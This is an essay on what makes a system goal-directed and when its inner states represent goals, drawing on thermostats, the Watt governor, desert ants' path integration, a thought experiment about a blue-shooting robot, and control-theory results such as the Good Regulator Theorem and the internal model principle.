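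These cases count against the claim that a system has a goal only if its behaviour reliably reaches it. The argument above relies only on the claim that reliable behaviour of the right kind is enough, so these cases do not refute it. But they do show a difference between explorers and simple machines. We can explain what the explorers were looking for only by mentioning their idea of the city. When mosquitoes gather at a warm plate with no blood behind it, we can say they are seeking a host that isn't there, but we can also say they are seeking warmth and have found it. If a system can pursue something that has never existed, and we cannot redescribe the pursuit in terms of something present, that is some evidence that the system represents its goal.

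### Which goal it is

In 1963, the American philosopher Israel Scheffler described a cat crouching in front of a mousehole from which no mouse comes out. He asked what makes catching a mouse the cat's goal, when the crouching would suit catching a bird just as well. Even successful behaviour has many outcomes. A falcon that catches a vole also gets closer to the ground, tires its wings and reduces the number of voles, and it may do all of these from many starting points and despite obstacles.

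An experimenter can often separate outcomes that normally occur together. In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright gave the example of some freshwater plankton that move up and down during the day. In nature this keeps both the light around them and their oxygen supply roughly constant, because oxygen varies with sunlight. Experiments with artificial lamps show that the plankton follow the light. Wright concluded that constant light is the goal of the behaviour and constant oxygen is its function, the benefit that explains why the plankton have it. The same reasoning applies to a missile that turns away from an aircraft to chase a burning flare. Its behaviour is directed at a strong source of heat, which is usually an aircraft.

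This method works well if the system responds to a signal we can vary. It also tends to give simple systems more modest goals than their builders or evolutionary history would suggest, such as warmth rather than an aircraft or a meal.

### Asking what the system would have done

The cat's case seems to depend on what would have happened in other circumstances. If a mouse had come out, the cat would have chased it and kept chasing it when it dodged. With a lower gain, the overshooting machine would have reached the light. A goal might then be the outcome that a system would persistently bring about in suitable conditions, even if it never does.

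Tugby thinks this is the best repair available to those who want to explain goals in purely mechanical terms. He doubts that it works, because philosophers who tried the same thing with dispositions such as fragility ran into a series of counterexamples.

A possible definition of a "live" electric wire, that current would flow if a conductor touched it, fails in some cases. If a device would cut the power at the instant of contact, no current would flow, even though the wire was live until then. Similarly, a cat may have the goal of catching a mouse when its owner would offer it salmon as soon as a mouse appeared. The cat would then lose interest in the mouse and not catch it, even though catching one was its goal until then.

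We could follow a proposal by the philosopher David Lewis and consider only cases in which the cat keeps the relevant inner properties for long enough. That deals with the salmon example, but not with outside interference, such as strange shadows that disorient a hunting bird and make it miss every time. The repair would also still supply too many goals. Scheffler pointed out that the cat would have gone after a bowl of cream if one had appeared, even though it was not waiting for cream.

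A further proviso might rule out obstacles, but a list of every possible obstacle would be endless. If an obstacle is instead defined as whatever prevents the outcome, the definition means only that the system would reach its goal unless something stopped it, which is true of any system and any outcome. Tugby finds the record of attempts at a good definition discouraging but does not claim to have proved that one is impossible.

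For a simple machine, the position is better than he suggests. An engineer who knows a missile's speed, its tightest turn and its sensor's field of view can work out which targets it would reach. These conditions come from the mechanism, so they are neither endless nor trivial. They are much harder to state for a cat, whose interests change from minute to minute and whose brain nobody can analyse in this way.

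Tugby also borrows an example from the philosopher Douglas Ehring, in which a bird of prey always wounds its victims and never kills them. Its behaviour is persistent with respect to wounding, but by assumption its real goal is to kill. Something other than the pattern of behaviour must make that true, perhaps an inner representation or the bird's evolutionary history. A missile that always passed one metre behind its target would have nothing further inside it to make hitting the target its goal. We could say that its makers wanted it to hit, and that the missile itself is directed at a point one metre behind the target.

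### Represented, projected or neither

The philosopher Samir Okasha presents a choice. Either a system has an inner representation of its goal, or observers project the goal onto it.

Representation would explain how the cat can have a goal even if no mouse appears, since the cat could still have mice in mind. But if every goal required representation, the thermostat and the missile would have no goals unless they too had inner states that stand for what they bring about. Tugby finds it hard to see how such simple systems could literally have such states.

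The projection view does not explain what the word "goal" refers to when we apply it to a thermostat. It may explain why we use the word, and it has some appeal given how freely people choose their descriptions. But if someone cuts the wire between the thermostat and its boiler, the house gets cold, even though observers who don't know about the cut may go on saying that the system is trying to keep it warm. The wire affects the temperature regardless of how anyone interprets the system.

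Xabier Barandiaran and Tiago Rama are among the philosophers who defend goal-directedness without representation. One defence, for living things, appeals to what the behaviour does for the organism. A bacterium that stops finding food will die, so food matters to it in a way that does not depend on an observer. This is a reason to count food as its goal, rather than the many other things it reaches. The approach works less well for a honeybee that dies after stinging, and it gives no goal to a missile, which destroys itself when it succeeds.

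Tugby instead explores the possibility that goal-directedness is a real property in its own right. A system would then behave persistently because it is goal-directed, much as current would flow from a wire because the wire is live. This view accounts well for failure, because a system can have the property without ever reaching its goal. But the connection between a missile's sensor and its fins already explains what the missile would do, and it is unclear what a further property would add.

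### The blue-minimizing robot

In *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, Scott Alexander (2011) imagines a robot with a camera and a laser. It moves forward a certain distance, sweeps its camera across the scene and measures the blue in the image. If there is enough blue, it stops, fires its laser at the blue part and continues. Anyone who watched it for a while would say that its goal was to rid the world of blue objects.

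Alexander then puts the robot in a room with a grey projector that casts a hologram of a blue object. The robot fires at the hologram on every visit and ignores the projector, although destroying the projector is the only way to remove the hologram. Next he fits the camera with a lens that inverts colours. The robot now shoots yellow objects and ignores blue ones, and it does not try to remove the lens or resist the person fitting it. Adding a module with human-level intelligence does not change what the robot shoots, because the old program still controls the laser.

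We could still say the robot has a goal if we added exceptions for holograms and lenses, but Alexander compares this to overfitting a curve. He concludes that the robot executes behaviour and does not maximize or minimize anything. Getting rid of blue was its builders' goal.

Readers of the post disagreed about this. One commenter defended perceptual control theory, which holds that organisms act to control what they perceive. He thought denying the robot a goal because it runs a program was like denying it a goal because it is made of atoms. In his view, the number of blue objects is the controlled variable, the set point is zero, and the laser fires when there is an error. The robot would fail if blue objects could survive the laser, but it would still be a control system.

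A second commenter thought the theory should say that the robot minimizes its perception of blue. This commenter doubted that a program for scanning and shooting really had that goal, and held that all goals are labels in observers' minds. A third said the robot has no goal, because it does not rank states of the world. At most, it prefers seeing blue and shooting to seeing blue and not shooting. Even that is doubtful, as someone else pointed out, because a blue-tinted mirror would lead the robot to shoot itself, which would end its shooting.

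Alexander replied that a robot that really had the goal of killing terrorists would stop a hacker from reprogramming it. If the blue robot's goal were to minimize its perception of blue, it would shoot its own camera once and then stay still.

These are tests of outcome-guided choice, and the robot fails them. A thermostat would fail them too. It lets a room go cold when an oven warms its sensor, and it does not prevent anyone from turning its dial. Yet in the same exchange Alexander accepted that the thermostat is a control system, and contrasted it with the robot, which he saw as only responding to a stimulus.

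The robot and the thermostat differ in degree. If a blue object survives the first shot and is still in view on the next sweep, the robot shoots again, so it does respond to the results of its actions. Once the object is out of view, the robot makes no further correction. Its behaviour persists over a much narrower range of disturbances than the thermostat's.

Like the lamps in the plankton case, the inverting lens separates two things, here blue objects and blue in the camera's image. The robot goes on removing what looks blue, so if its behaviour is directed at anything, it is directed at reducing the blue in the image by shooting. It never shoots its own camera, which shows that it doesn't search for other means, just as a homing pursuer doesn't look for a way round a wall.

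Another commenter proposed a second robot that would behave in exactly the same way. It models the world as a grid of coloured cells, predicts that any blue cell it shoots will change colour, and gives a low value to the existence of blue cells. It would also fire at the hologram on every visit, but each time it would falsely predict a change of colour, whereas the first robot predicts nothing.

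## When an inner state represents a goal

Two robots can shoot at blue objects in exactly the same way even though only one predicts what its shots will do. Behaviour alone may therefore not show whether a system represents its goal, so we have to look at how its parts work. We also need to know what would make one of those parts a representation.

### McFarland's three types

The biologist David McFarland divided systems that reach goals into three types, and *Guilty Robots* (2009), a blog post about his book *Guilty Robots, Happy Dogs*, defines them. A goal-achieving system changes its behaviour when it reaches a goal, for instance by stopping. A goal-seeking system works towards a goal "without the goal being represented within the system". In a goal-directed system, a representation of the goal guides the behaviour.

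A cleaning robot that needs to recharge could belong to any of these types. If it wanders at random and stops when it touches its charger, it is goal-achieving. If it steers towards an infrared beacon on the charger, it is goal-seeking. It is goal-directed only if an inner state that represents being on the charger helps steer it.

Many psychologists use the word "goal" only when there is a representation. *GOALIATH*, a paper on goal-directed behaviour, quotes a definition of goals as "internal representations of desired states". *On Having a Goal* quotes another, in which having a goal means representing a future object and being committed to approaching or avoiding it. The definitions differ on whether a goal represents a state or an object.

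McFarland's scheme has trouble classifying the thermostat. *Goal attaining systems* (2011), another blog post on the scheme, lists the thermostat beside human planning as goal-directed, and describes this type as a system with feedback control. But a homing missile also uses feedback, and it may contain no signal that represents the collision. The wax valve in a car's cooling system regulates temperature without any record of the temperature it maintains. If feedback is enough, the missile and the valve are goal-directed too, and "goal-seeking" no longer covers the devices it seems to describe best. If the thermostat is instead goal-directed because it has a dial for setting the temperature, then adding a dial to a goal-seeking heater would make it goal-directed.

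McFarland came to doubt that anything is goal-directed. In *Goals, No-Goals and Own Goals*, McFarland, Montefiore and colleagues (1989) debated whether science needs the idea of goal-directedness. McFarland questioned its use in the study of animals, while the philosopher Alan Montefiore argued that nobody can explain the meaningful use of language without it. Okasha (2022) reports in *Goal Attributions in Biology* that McFarland regarded even people's belief that they have goals as a delusion produced by natural selection, apparently because he did not believe in mental representation.

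### The reference signal as a purpose

A thermostat's dial sets what engineers call a reference signal. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*, a chapter of *The Things We Do*, explains the idea with a car's cruise control. The driver presses a button at 65 mph, and the system stores a signal for that speed. A part called the comparator subtracts the measured speed from the stored one. At 70 mph the result is −5, so the system reduces the fuel. It has no information about hills, headwinds or a trailer, and needs none as long as it can measure the speed.

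Powers (1978), the engineer who developed perceptual control theory, wrote in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* that "purpose" is another name for a reference signal in a living thing. He thought a diagram in Wiener's *Cybernetics* had misled psychologists by labelling the reference signal "input". A machine does receive this signal from outside, because a person sets it with a dial, but psychologists took "input" to mean a sensory stimulus. Powers held that an animal's reference signal arises inside its body and that nobody outside can set it directly.

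He illustrates this with a common laboratory task in which a person keeps a pointer beside a mark on a screen. The experimenter calls any gap between the two an error. But the person could choose to hold the pointer some way to the left of the mark, as a navigator may steer a few degrees off the intended compass course to allow for the difference between magnetic and true north. The experimenter's only recourse would then be to stop the experiment and persuade the person to aim for the mark again. The gap is the person's error only if the person has adopted the experimenter's purpose.

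On this account a goal can affect the present without any influence from the future, because the signal exists before the state it specifies. The account also suggests an experiment, such as turning a thermostat down from 20 °C to 15 °C. The boiler stops, although nothing about the room has changed. Okasha thinks some animal behaviour works similarly. An inner state represents the goal, and the system compares this goal with the actual state and acts to bring the two together. He adds that the representation need not be conscious.

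A homing device may have no such signal to change. Let p be the sensor's reading, r the reference signal and K the gain. A loop with a comparator produces the output

u = K(r − p).

If the device only ever has to bring p to zero, an engineer can leave out the comparator and wire the sensor to the fins so that

u = −Kp.

The device behaves exactly as it would with r set to zero, but nothing in the simpler circuit corresponds to r. Its set point is a property of how the whole loop behaves. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama similarly treat the goals of living things as temporary attractors, states towards which an organism's interaction with its surroundings tends.

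Even a separate reference signal may not represent a state of the world. Cruise control measures how fast the wheels turn. If the owner fits wheels that are 5 per cent smaller, the system still brings the measured speed to 65 mph, but the car travels at just under 62. The comparator registers no error because the reference signal specifies a sensor reading, which corresponds to 65 mph only with the original wheels.

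Powers accepted this and built his theory on it. He called any effects of a system's actions that the system never senses "irrelevant side effects". His account describes cruise control well but is less convincing for some human purposes. A woman who makes a will may want her niece to have the house after her death, an outcome she will never perceive. Powers could say that she is controlling her present impression that the will is valid. But if a pill gave her the same impression, she would still have a reason to see a lawyer instead.

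Goals and beliefs may nevertheless use the same kind of inner state. *In search of a principled theory of the ‘value’ of knowledge* argues that the same visual image can serve as a belief about how the world is or as a goal to bring about, depending only on how it is used. In a cruise control, a voltage on one wire indicates the car's current speed, and the same voltage on another wire sets the target speed. To decide whether either voltage represents anything, we need criteria that apply to inner states in general.

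### What a representation has to do

One criterion is that a representation stands in for something absent. The philosopher John Haugeland proposed in 1991 that a system needs representations when it must deal with things that are not reliably present to it, and that a representation guides its behaviour in their place. He also required the representation to belong to a wider scheme, in which the system's related states could stand for other things.

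In 1994, Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio called a task "representation-hungry" if it involves things that are absent, imaginary or merely possible. They also applied the term to tasks that require the same response to things with no simple physical feature in common, such as all the valuable objects in a room.

Pursuing a goal is not always representation-hungry, even though a goal that has not been reached is absent. A system can often respond to something present that leads to the goal. A thermostat, for example, responds to the cold air around it before the warm room exists. The explorers who searched for El Dorado had no comparable cue to follow, so their search depended on representing the goal.

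A representation must also be capable of error. A fuel gauge stuck at half full is wrong when the tank is empty, because its function is to show how much fuel there is. Puddles usually form after rain, but a puddle from a burst pipe is not an error, because puddles don't have the function of indicating rain. In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), the philosopher Nicholas Shea bases what a state represents partly on functions like the gauge's, which natural selection or learning can give to parts of an animal.

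This criterion needs some adjustment for goals. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe compared a shopper's list with the list made by a detective who follows him. If the basket doesn't match the shopper's list, the mistake is in the shopping, but if it doesn't match the detective's list, the mistake is in the list. A goal is like the shopper's list, so a thermostat set to 20 °C in a room at 17 °C has not made a mistake. A system can make a mistake when it stops as if it had reached its goal although it has not. For example, an oven may warm the thermostat, so that the boiler shuts off while the house is still cold. This is a mistake only if the setting concerns the temperature of the house rather than that of the sensor.

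The most disputed criterion is that the system must use the state as a representation. William Ramsey argued in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007) that many inner states merely pass an effect along. A gun's firing pin, for example, carries the effect of pulling the trigger to the cartridge. The pin's movement reliably follows the trigger's, but nobody thinks it represents the trigger.

Ramsey was more willing to accept inner maps and models. Suppose a toy car gets through an S-shaped track because its steering follows a groove of the same shape in a card inside it. The car succeeds because the two shapes match, and it would crash with the card for a different track. Another car might get through by turning away whenever its bumper touched a wall, but nothing inside it would match the track.

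In *Action control, forward models and expected rewards*, Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues (2021) apply Ramsey's point to robots. If a robot's surroundings only supply feedback that adjusts its settings, that feedback may cause the robot's behaviour without representing anything. Shea's standard for representation is easier to meet. On his view, a signal that correlates with something can represent it if the system depends on that correlation to do its job.

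### The Watt governor dispute

The Watt governor is a device that keeps a steam engine's speed steady. The engine turns an upright spindle with two hinged arms, each with a heavy ball at the end. As the spindle turns faster, the arms swing outwards, and a linkage closes the steam valve. If the arms have length L and the spindle turns at ω radians per second, the arms settle at an angle θ from the vertical, where

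cos θ = g/(Lω²)

and g is the acceleration due to gravity. With arms 30 cm long, the angle is 34 degrees at 60 turns a minute and 47 degrees at 66.

In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder used the governor to argue that minds might work without representations. He compared it with an imaginary computational governor, a comparison that *Dynamics and Decomposition* also discusses. The computational governor would measure the engine's speed, compare it with the desired speed, calculate how far to move the valve, move it, and start again. Watt's device does not go through any such steps. Van Gelder's main argument runs roughly as follows:

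1. A representation stands in for some state of affairs and so enables the system to behave appropriately towards it.
2. If a system contains representations, describing them as representations should help to explain how it works.
3. The best candidate in the governor is the angle of the arms, which might represent the engine's speed.
4. The angle correlates with the speed, but so do many things that represent nothing, so the correlation is not enough.
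5. We can explain how the governor works, using equations for the angle and the speed, without describing the angle as a representation.
6. Therefore, we have no reason to think that the governor represents the engine's speed.

Van Gelder also thought that the relationship between angle and speed was too complex to count as representation. The formula above holds only once the arms have settled. If a machine disconnects and the engine surges from 60 turns a minute to 66, the arms take a moment to rise. As they rise, they close the valve, which slows the engine and in turn affects the arms, so the angle and the speed continuously influence each other.

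In *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998), William Bechtel replied that the angle does represent the speed. On his account, representation involves something represented, something that stands in for it, and something that uses the stand-in. In the governor, these are the engine's speed, the angle of the arms and the valve mechanism. The valve cannot respond to the speed directly, so Watt needed a part that turned the speed into a position. Describing the angle as a stand-in for the speed therefore explains why the arms are there, which is a reason to reject the fifth step of van Gelder's argument.

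Bechtel's reply seems right about that step. A fuel gauge's needle represents the fuel level, even though we could explain the gauge by describing its float, wires and needle without mentioning representation. The delay in the arms is also consistent with his view. While the arms are still rising, they briefly misrepresent the speed, and we expect representations to be capable of error. The mutual influence doesn't rule out representation either, since a driver who watches the speedometer changes the speed it shows.

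But Bechtel's account may count too many things as representations. A firing pin also comes between one thing and another that responds to it, and Ramsey would say that the governor's arms are a relay of the same kind. In a discussion of the blog post *Feedback Control without Information Processing*, one commenter took the opposite view, that the governor transforms information twice, first into the angle of an arm and then into the opening or closing of a valve. The angle probably does represent the speed by Shea's standard, because Watt designed the device to depend on the correlation between them, but probably not by Ramsey's.

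More elaborate descriptions do not resolve this. *Predictions in the eye of the beholder* (2020) describes the governor mathematically as if it were reducing errors in its predictions about the engine, but argues that the predictive model belongs to an outside observer's description. Clark and Toribio doubted that the example could tell us much about minds, because the engine's speed acts on the arms all the time and the governor never has to deal with anything absent.

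Even if Bechtel is right, the angle represents only the engine's present speed. The builders may have wanted 60 turns a minute, but no part of the governor represents that target. The speed the engine settles at depends on the length of the arms, the linkage and the shape of the valve. With a simple governor, it also varies with the load, because a heavier load needs a wider valve opening, which requires lower arms and therefore a slightly lower speed.

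### The desert ant's home vector

Desert ants of the genus *Cataglyphis* hunt for food on open ground, where the nest may be a small hole they cannot see from a distance. An ant winds about on its way out, but once it finds food it runs almost straight home. It does this by path integration, keeping a running total of how far it has gone in each direction. It judges direction from the sky and distance from its strides.

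If each stretch of the outward journey is an arrow s on a map, the home vector h, the arrow from the ant back to the nest, is

h = −(s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ).

An ant that has walked 30 m east and 40 m north has a home vector 50 m long, pointing 37 degrees west of south. As it runs home, each stride changes the vector, which reaches zero at the nest.

Researchers can make the vector wrong by moving the ant. Suppose they catch this ant at the food, carry it 100 m east in a closed container and release it. It will run about 50 m in the compass direction that led from the food to the nest, and arrive about 100 m east of the nest. There it will begin to search for the nest in widening loops. If researchers instead catch an ant just as it reaches the nest, its vector is already near zero, so after being moved it starts to search almost at once.

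The ants' measure of distance can also be wrong. In 2006 Matthias Wittlinger, Rüdiger Wehner and Harald Wolf let ants walk 10 m to a feeder and then changed the length of their legs. Ants with stilts made of pig bristles ran about 15 m before they began searching for the nest, and ants with shortened legs ran less than 6 m. Both groups had apparently taken about the right number of strides, but the strides were longer or shorter than on the way out.

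A robot that homes on a lamp would not make these mistakes, because it would turn towards the lamp from anywhere it could see it. The ant makes them because its vector stands in for a nest that it cannot sense. The vector also meets Haugeland's requirement that a representation belong to a wider scheme, since it can take any length and direction.

If a barrier forces a homing ant to one side, the ant then takes a new course towards the nest, in a direction it may never have travelled before. A sceptic might compare the vector to a spring that winds up on the way out and unwinds on the way home, but a spring would not supply that new direction. The vector works more like the toy car's groove than like a firing pin, because the ant gets home only if the vector matches the real direction and distance of the nest.

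The home vector most clearly represents the position of the nest, which is the ant's target. The goal state, being at the nest, may have no representation of its own, since the ant only has to run until the vector reaches zero. The ant also updates the vector on the way out, when it is not trying to go home, so having the vector is not enough to make home its goal. Once the ant finds food, the vector begins to steer it.

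Ants can also run back to a good feeding place, apparently by remembering its vector and moving until their present vector matches it. The remembered vector is then a set point stored in memory, like the number in a digital thermostat, whereas the set point for home, a vector of zero, could be part of the wiring.

The displaced ant's search is further evidence that its behaviour is directed at reaching the nest. *Foundations of human spatial problem solving* distinguishes rules from goals by what counts as an error. An animal following a rule errs when it fails to produce the action the stimulus calls for, while an animal pursuing a goal errs when it fails to reach the final state. The displaced ant has followed its vector correctly, yet it starts searching when the vector runs out. Another rule could still produce this search, if it applies when the vector is near zero and the ant has not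 found the nest.

### Five cases compared

The table applies the criteria to five systems. Its last column distinguishes between the target, the goal state and the outcome of the system's own action.

| System | Does a state stand in for something absent? | Can it be wrong? | Does the system use it as a stand-in? | What the system may represent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wired homing device | No, the target drives the sensor throughout | Yes, if its job is to detect aircraft and it follows a flare | Disputed, as it may be only a relay | The target's present direction |
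| Thermostat with a dial | Perhaps, the setting may stand for a temperature the room lacks | Yes, if the setting concerns the room and an oven warms the sensor | Disputed, with a better case if it compares two signals | A goal state, or only a sensor reading |
| Watt governor | No, the engine drives the arms throughout | Yes, briefly, while the arms lag behind the speed | Yes for Bechtel, no by Ramsey's standard | The engine's present speed |
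| Desert ant with a home vector | Yes, the nest is out of sight | Yes, after researchers move the ant or alter its legs | Yes, the vector sets its course and distance | The target's position, and perhaps a goal state |
| Person planning a trip | Yes, the journey has not happened | Yes, for example about a timetable | Yes, in comparing and revising plans | The target, the goal state and the outcomes of actions |

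The thermostat is the hardest to classify because the answer depends on its design. In many older models, a coil made of two metals bends as the temperature changes and tips a switch. Turning the dial rotates the coil so that it tips the switch at a different temperature, which looks much like adjusting the wiring. A digital model set to 20 degrees stores that number and compares it with the reading from its sensor. The stored number is a better candidate for a representation, even though both models may switch the boiler at the same temperatures. Neither model represents what will happen if the boiler comes on.

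A woman planning to attend a wedding in Lisbon represents all three things, and she can be wrong about each. She may have the wrong address for the church, which is her target. She may sit down at the wrong wedding and believe she has reached her goal state. Or she may expect the 7.40 train to get her to the airport in time when it no longer runs on Saturdays, which is a mistake about the outcome of an action.

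The woman is making an outcome-guided choice, and *The why, what, where, when and how of goal-directed choice* sets much the same conditions for calling an action goal-directed. The ant's vector can steer it home without any comparison of where different runs would lead, so the vector is not evidence of such a choice. To find out whether an animal makes such comparisons, researchers need other experiments, such as changing how much the animal wants the outcome.

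Reinforcement learning, a method by which computer programs learn from rewards, gives the parts of such a choice a mathematical form. When a program has a model of what its actions lead to, it can choose the action a with the highest value of

Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

where s is the present state, s′ is a possible next state, P is the probability that the action leads there, and V is how good it would be to be there. Suppose the woman gives catching her flight a value of 100 and missing it a value of 0. If the train gives her a 95 per cent chance of catching it and the bus a 70 per cent chance, the train scores 95 and the bus 70. Her estimate of what each action would lead to is in P, and what she wants is in V. If she learned that the wedding was off, V would change while P stayed the same.

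Rusanen and colleagues argue that the models behind such choices are representations because they stand in for the expected outcomes of actions. They add that the states in these models belong to an environment that the program's designers specified. A robot may predict that an action will lead to a state its program labels "grasping a leaf." Whether that prediction is about a real hand and leaf depends on how well the program's states correspond to them.

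## Whether every good controller must contain a model

A thermostat can keep a room warm and a homing missile can hit an aircraft, apparently without an inner model of the room or the chase. Several mathematical results seem to rule this out. Conant and Ashby (1970) argued in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* that anyone who builds a good regulator, their word for a controller, also builds a model, even if unintentionally. They thought the same was true of brains, because a brain regulates the conditions an organism needs to survive. If they were right, the missile must either contain a model we have overlooked or be a poor regulator.

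### What Conant and Ashby proved

In their setting, disturbances affect a system, a regulator acts, and the system and regulator together determine an outcome. In one of their examples, a hunter shoots at a pheasant. The wind and the bird's angle of flight are disturbances, the bird and the gun are part of the system, the hunter's brain is the regulator, and a good outcome is a hit.

The theorem itself does not use good outcomes. It counts a regulator as successful if the outcomes vary as little as possible, and it measures their variation by entropy,

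H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the probability of each outcome. Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain, and it rises as the probabilities spread out.

Suppose the weather is cold, mild or hot with equal probability, and a regulator can heat a room, cool it or leave it alone. It always cools the room on hot days and leaves it alone on mild days, but it heats the room on only half of the cold days. The room is comfortable with probability 5/6 and chilly with probability 1/6, so the entropy of the room's state is 0.65 bits. If the regulator heated the room on every cold day, the entropy would be zero.

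The proof generalizes this example. If a regulator responds to the same state of the system in two ways that lead to different outcomes, it could instead always choose the response whose outcome is already more common. That would make the outcome probabilities more uneven and lower the entropy, so the original regulator was not optimal. An optimal regulator may still choose at random between actions with the same outcome, but Conant and Ashby regard this as needless complexity. The simplest optimal regulator assigns one action to each state of the system, and they call such a regulator a model of the system. They accept that equally successful but more complex regulators need not be models.

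This is a very weak sense of "model". As *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) points out, the rule may assign the same action to every state. If an unheated cellar stays at 12 °C in all weathers, a regulator that never does anything gives an entropy of zero, so it counts as a model of the weather. The same post borrows the example of a thermostat that reliably brings a room to 350 °F (177 °C). It is a good regulator by this standard because its outcomes hardly vary, even though the room is too hot to live in.

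The theorem also assumes that the regulator has perfect information about the system. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objects that a device could then count as a model by copying its input to its output. The proof does not require the regulator to infer the system's state from indirect evidence.

### Adding limited memory and later tasks

Wentworth's repair begins by giving the regulator only partial evidence. The regulator should then choose the action with the highest expected value, given the probabilities that the evidence supports. If two pieces of evidence support the same probabilities, the same action is best for both. A regulator that doesn't vary its actions needlessly therefore acts as if it had worked out the probabilities and used only those to choose.

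But a table listing the best action for each piece of evidence would produce the same behaviour without containing any probabilities. To show that a regulator must actually store a model, Wentworth adds further conditions:

1. The regulator makes the best possible decisions.
2. Some of its information arrives early, and it has to keep this until it decides.
3. It keeps as little information as it can without making worse decisions.
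4. Later information sets the task, and the tasks vary enough that any two different sets of probabilities call for different actions in at least one of them.

Suppose someone looks at the sky at breakfast and must use what they saw to make a decision in the afternoon. A clear sky means a 20 per cent chance of rain, a hazy or patchy sky 50 per cent, and a dark sky 80 per cent. If they will only have to decide whether to carry an umbrella, which is worth carrying when the chance of rain is above 30 per cent, they need to remember only "carry" or "don't carry". But they may instead have to decide whether to leave the washing out, which is a bad idea only when the chance is above 65 per cent. If they don't know which decision they will face, they must remember whether the chance was 20, 50 or 80 per cent, but not whether the sky was hazy or patchy.

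Under Wentworth's conditions, what the regulator stores corresponds one-to-one to the probabilities of the system's states, given the early evidence. The regulator can use any labels for these probabilities, as long as different probabilities have different labels. This is much closer to the ordinary meaning of "model", but the conditions are demanding. An animal that makes mistakes or has more memory than it needs does not meet them.

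### The internal model principle

Control engineers have a more precise result for linear systems. In *The internal model principle of control theory*, Wonham and Francis (1976) showed that a controller that brings the error to zero, and still does so when the system's properties change slightly, must use feedback and contain a copy of the disturbance's dynamics.

The heated room shows what such a copy can be. At a heat loss of 100 watts per degree, holding it at 20 °C when it is 5 °C outdoors takes 1,500 watts, which a proportional heater cannot supply without an error. The integral term that engineers add is a memory, I, that grows while the room is too cold and shrinks while it is too warm:

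heat = Ke + I, with dI/dt = ke,

where e is the set point minus the room's temperature, and K and k are gains. The memory stops changing only when e is zero. By then it has reached 1,500 watts and supplies all the heat. If the outdoor temperature falls to −5 °C, the room cools slightly and the memory grows until it reaches 2,500 watts, when the error is zero again.

A constant disturbance w obeys the equation dw/dt = 0. Once the error is zero, the controller's memory I obeys the same equation, dI/dt = 0. The controller contains a model only in the sense that its memory can reproduce a constant by itself. Sepulchre, Cecconi and colleagues (2025) note in *Regulation without calibration* that this memory needs no calibration because it can generate any constant. A mechanical example from the trade magazine *Machine Design* is a motor that must hold a platform in position against a steady force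 such as gravity.

The controller needs the memory because an error of zero tells it nothing about the weather. It must still supply 1,500 watts, so that figure has to come from its own state. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, turns this reasoning into a proof with four assumptions:

- Wherever the whole system starts, it settles into a pattern set by the outside signal.
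- The error becomes exactly zero and stays there.
- The controller responds to outside influences only when there is an error, and otherwise runs by itself.
- Any two states of the outside signal eventually make a difference to the controller's state.

It follows that the controller's states change in step with those of the outside signal, with a separate controller state for each.

A heater with an outdoor thermometer would not need this memory if it supplied 100 watts for every degree between the outdoor temperature and 20 °C. But if a draught raised the heat loss to 110 watts per degree, the same 1,500 watts would hold the room at only 18.6 °C. Wonham argues that a controller needs both error feedback and an internal model if regulation has to stay perfect across a wide enough range of such changes.

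Conant and Ashby were too pessimistic about feedback. They called control by error primitive and inferior, because an error must occur before the controller can respond, and they concluded that some variation always remains. They contrasted it with a cow's response to an icy wind. The cow's skin senses the cold, and the temperature in its brain rises without falling first. The integrating heater lets the room cool briefly when the weather changes, but removes the error completely if the new weather lasts.

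Cancelling other disturbances takes more than a constant. Suppose the outdoor temperature falls by one degree an hour. The heater must supply 100 watts more each hour, but the controller's memory grows only while there is an error. If k is 400 watts per hour for each degree of error, the room stays a quarter of a degree too cold. To cancel a daily cycle exactly, the controller would need a memory that rises and falls by itself every 24 hours. *Lecture Notes on Control System Theory and Design* (2020) extends the principle to sums of periodic signals, provided the designer knows their frequencies. Sepulchre and colleagues think exact copies of more complicated signals are unrealistic because real surroundings vary too much to have one correct setting.

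In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) question the assumption that the controller runs by itself once it has reached its goal. If draughts keep disturbing the room and the aim is to stay within half a degree of the set point, the controller has to keep reacting, so the proof does not apply. They also observe that the "model" in these proofs is a mathematical map between the controller and the rest of the system. An engineer defines this map from outside, and it need not correspond to a separate part of the controller.

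### Models that an observer attributes

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove more generally that an observer can interpret every good regulator as having a model of its environment. Their proof does not assume perfect information or zero error, but it covers only systems that change in discrete steps without randomness.

A simple thermostat illustrates their definitions. Suppose a room warms by one degree a minute with the heater on and cools by one degree a minute with it off. The thermostat turns the heater on at 20 °C or below, turns it off at 23 °C or above, and otherwise leaves it as it is.

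- The good set, G, contains the combinations of controller state and environment state that the observer counts as acceptable. Here it contains every combination with a temperature from 19 to 25 °C, a range that Virgo and colleagues also use.
- A regulating set, R, is a non-empty part of the good set that the system never leaves once it is inside. One such set contains 20, 21 and 22 °C with the heater on, and 21, 22 and 23 °C with it off.
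- The belief interpretation pairs each controller state x with the environment states y that occur with it in the regulating set: ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) ∈ R}. The observer therefore attributes to the thermostat the belief that the room is at 20 to 22 °C when the heater is on, and at 21 to 23 °C when it is off.

These attributed beliefs change as a careful person's would. Someone who knows that the heater is on and the room is at 20, 21 or 22 °C can infer that in a minute it will be at 21, 22 or 23 °C. If the thermostat then detects that the room is at least 23 °C, the only remaining possibility is 23 °C. The thermostat turns the heater off, and the observer now attributes to it the belief that the room is at 21, 22 or 23 °C. This belief is vaguer than necessary but still true, and the definition allows beliefs to lose detail.

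Virgo and colleagues prove that the beliefs given by a set R update consistently in this way exactly when the system can never leave R. So a controller is a good regulator if and only if an observer can attribute to it consistent beliefs in which its goal is always met.

Another observer could pick the largest regulating set, which contains 19 to 24 °C with the heater on and 20 to 25 °C with it off, and so attribute vaguer beliefs to the same thermostat. Observers also decide which temperatures count as good. But these choices are not arbitrary, since no regulating set would exist if someone cut the wire to the heater and the room went cold.

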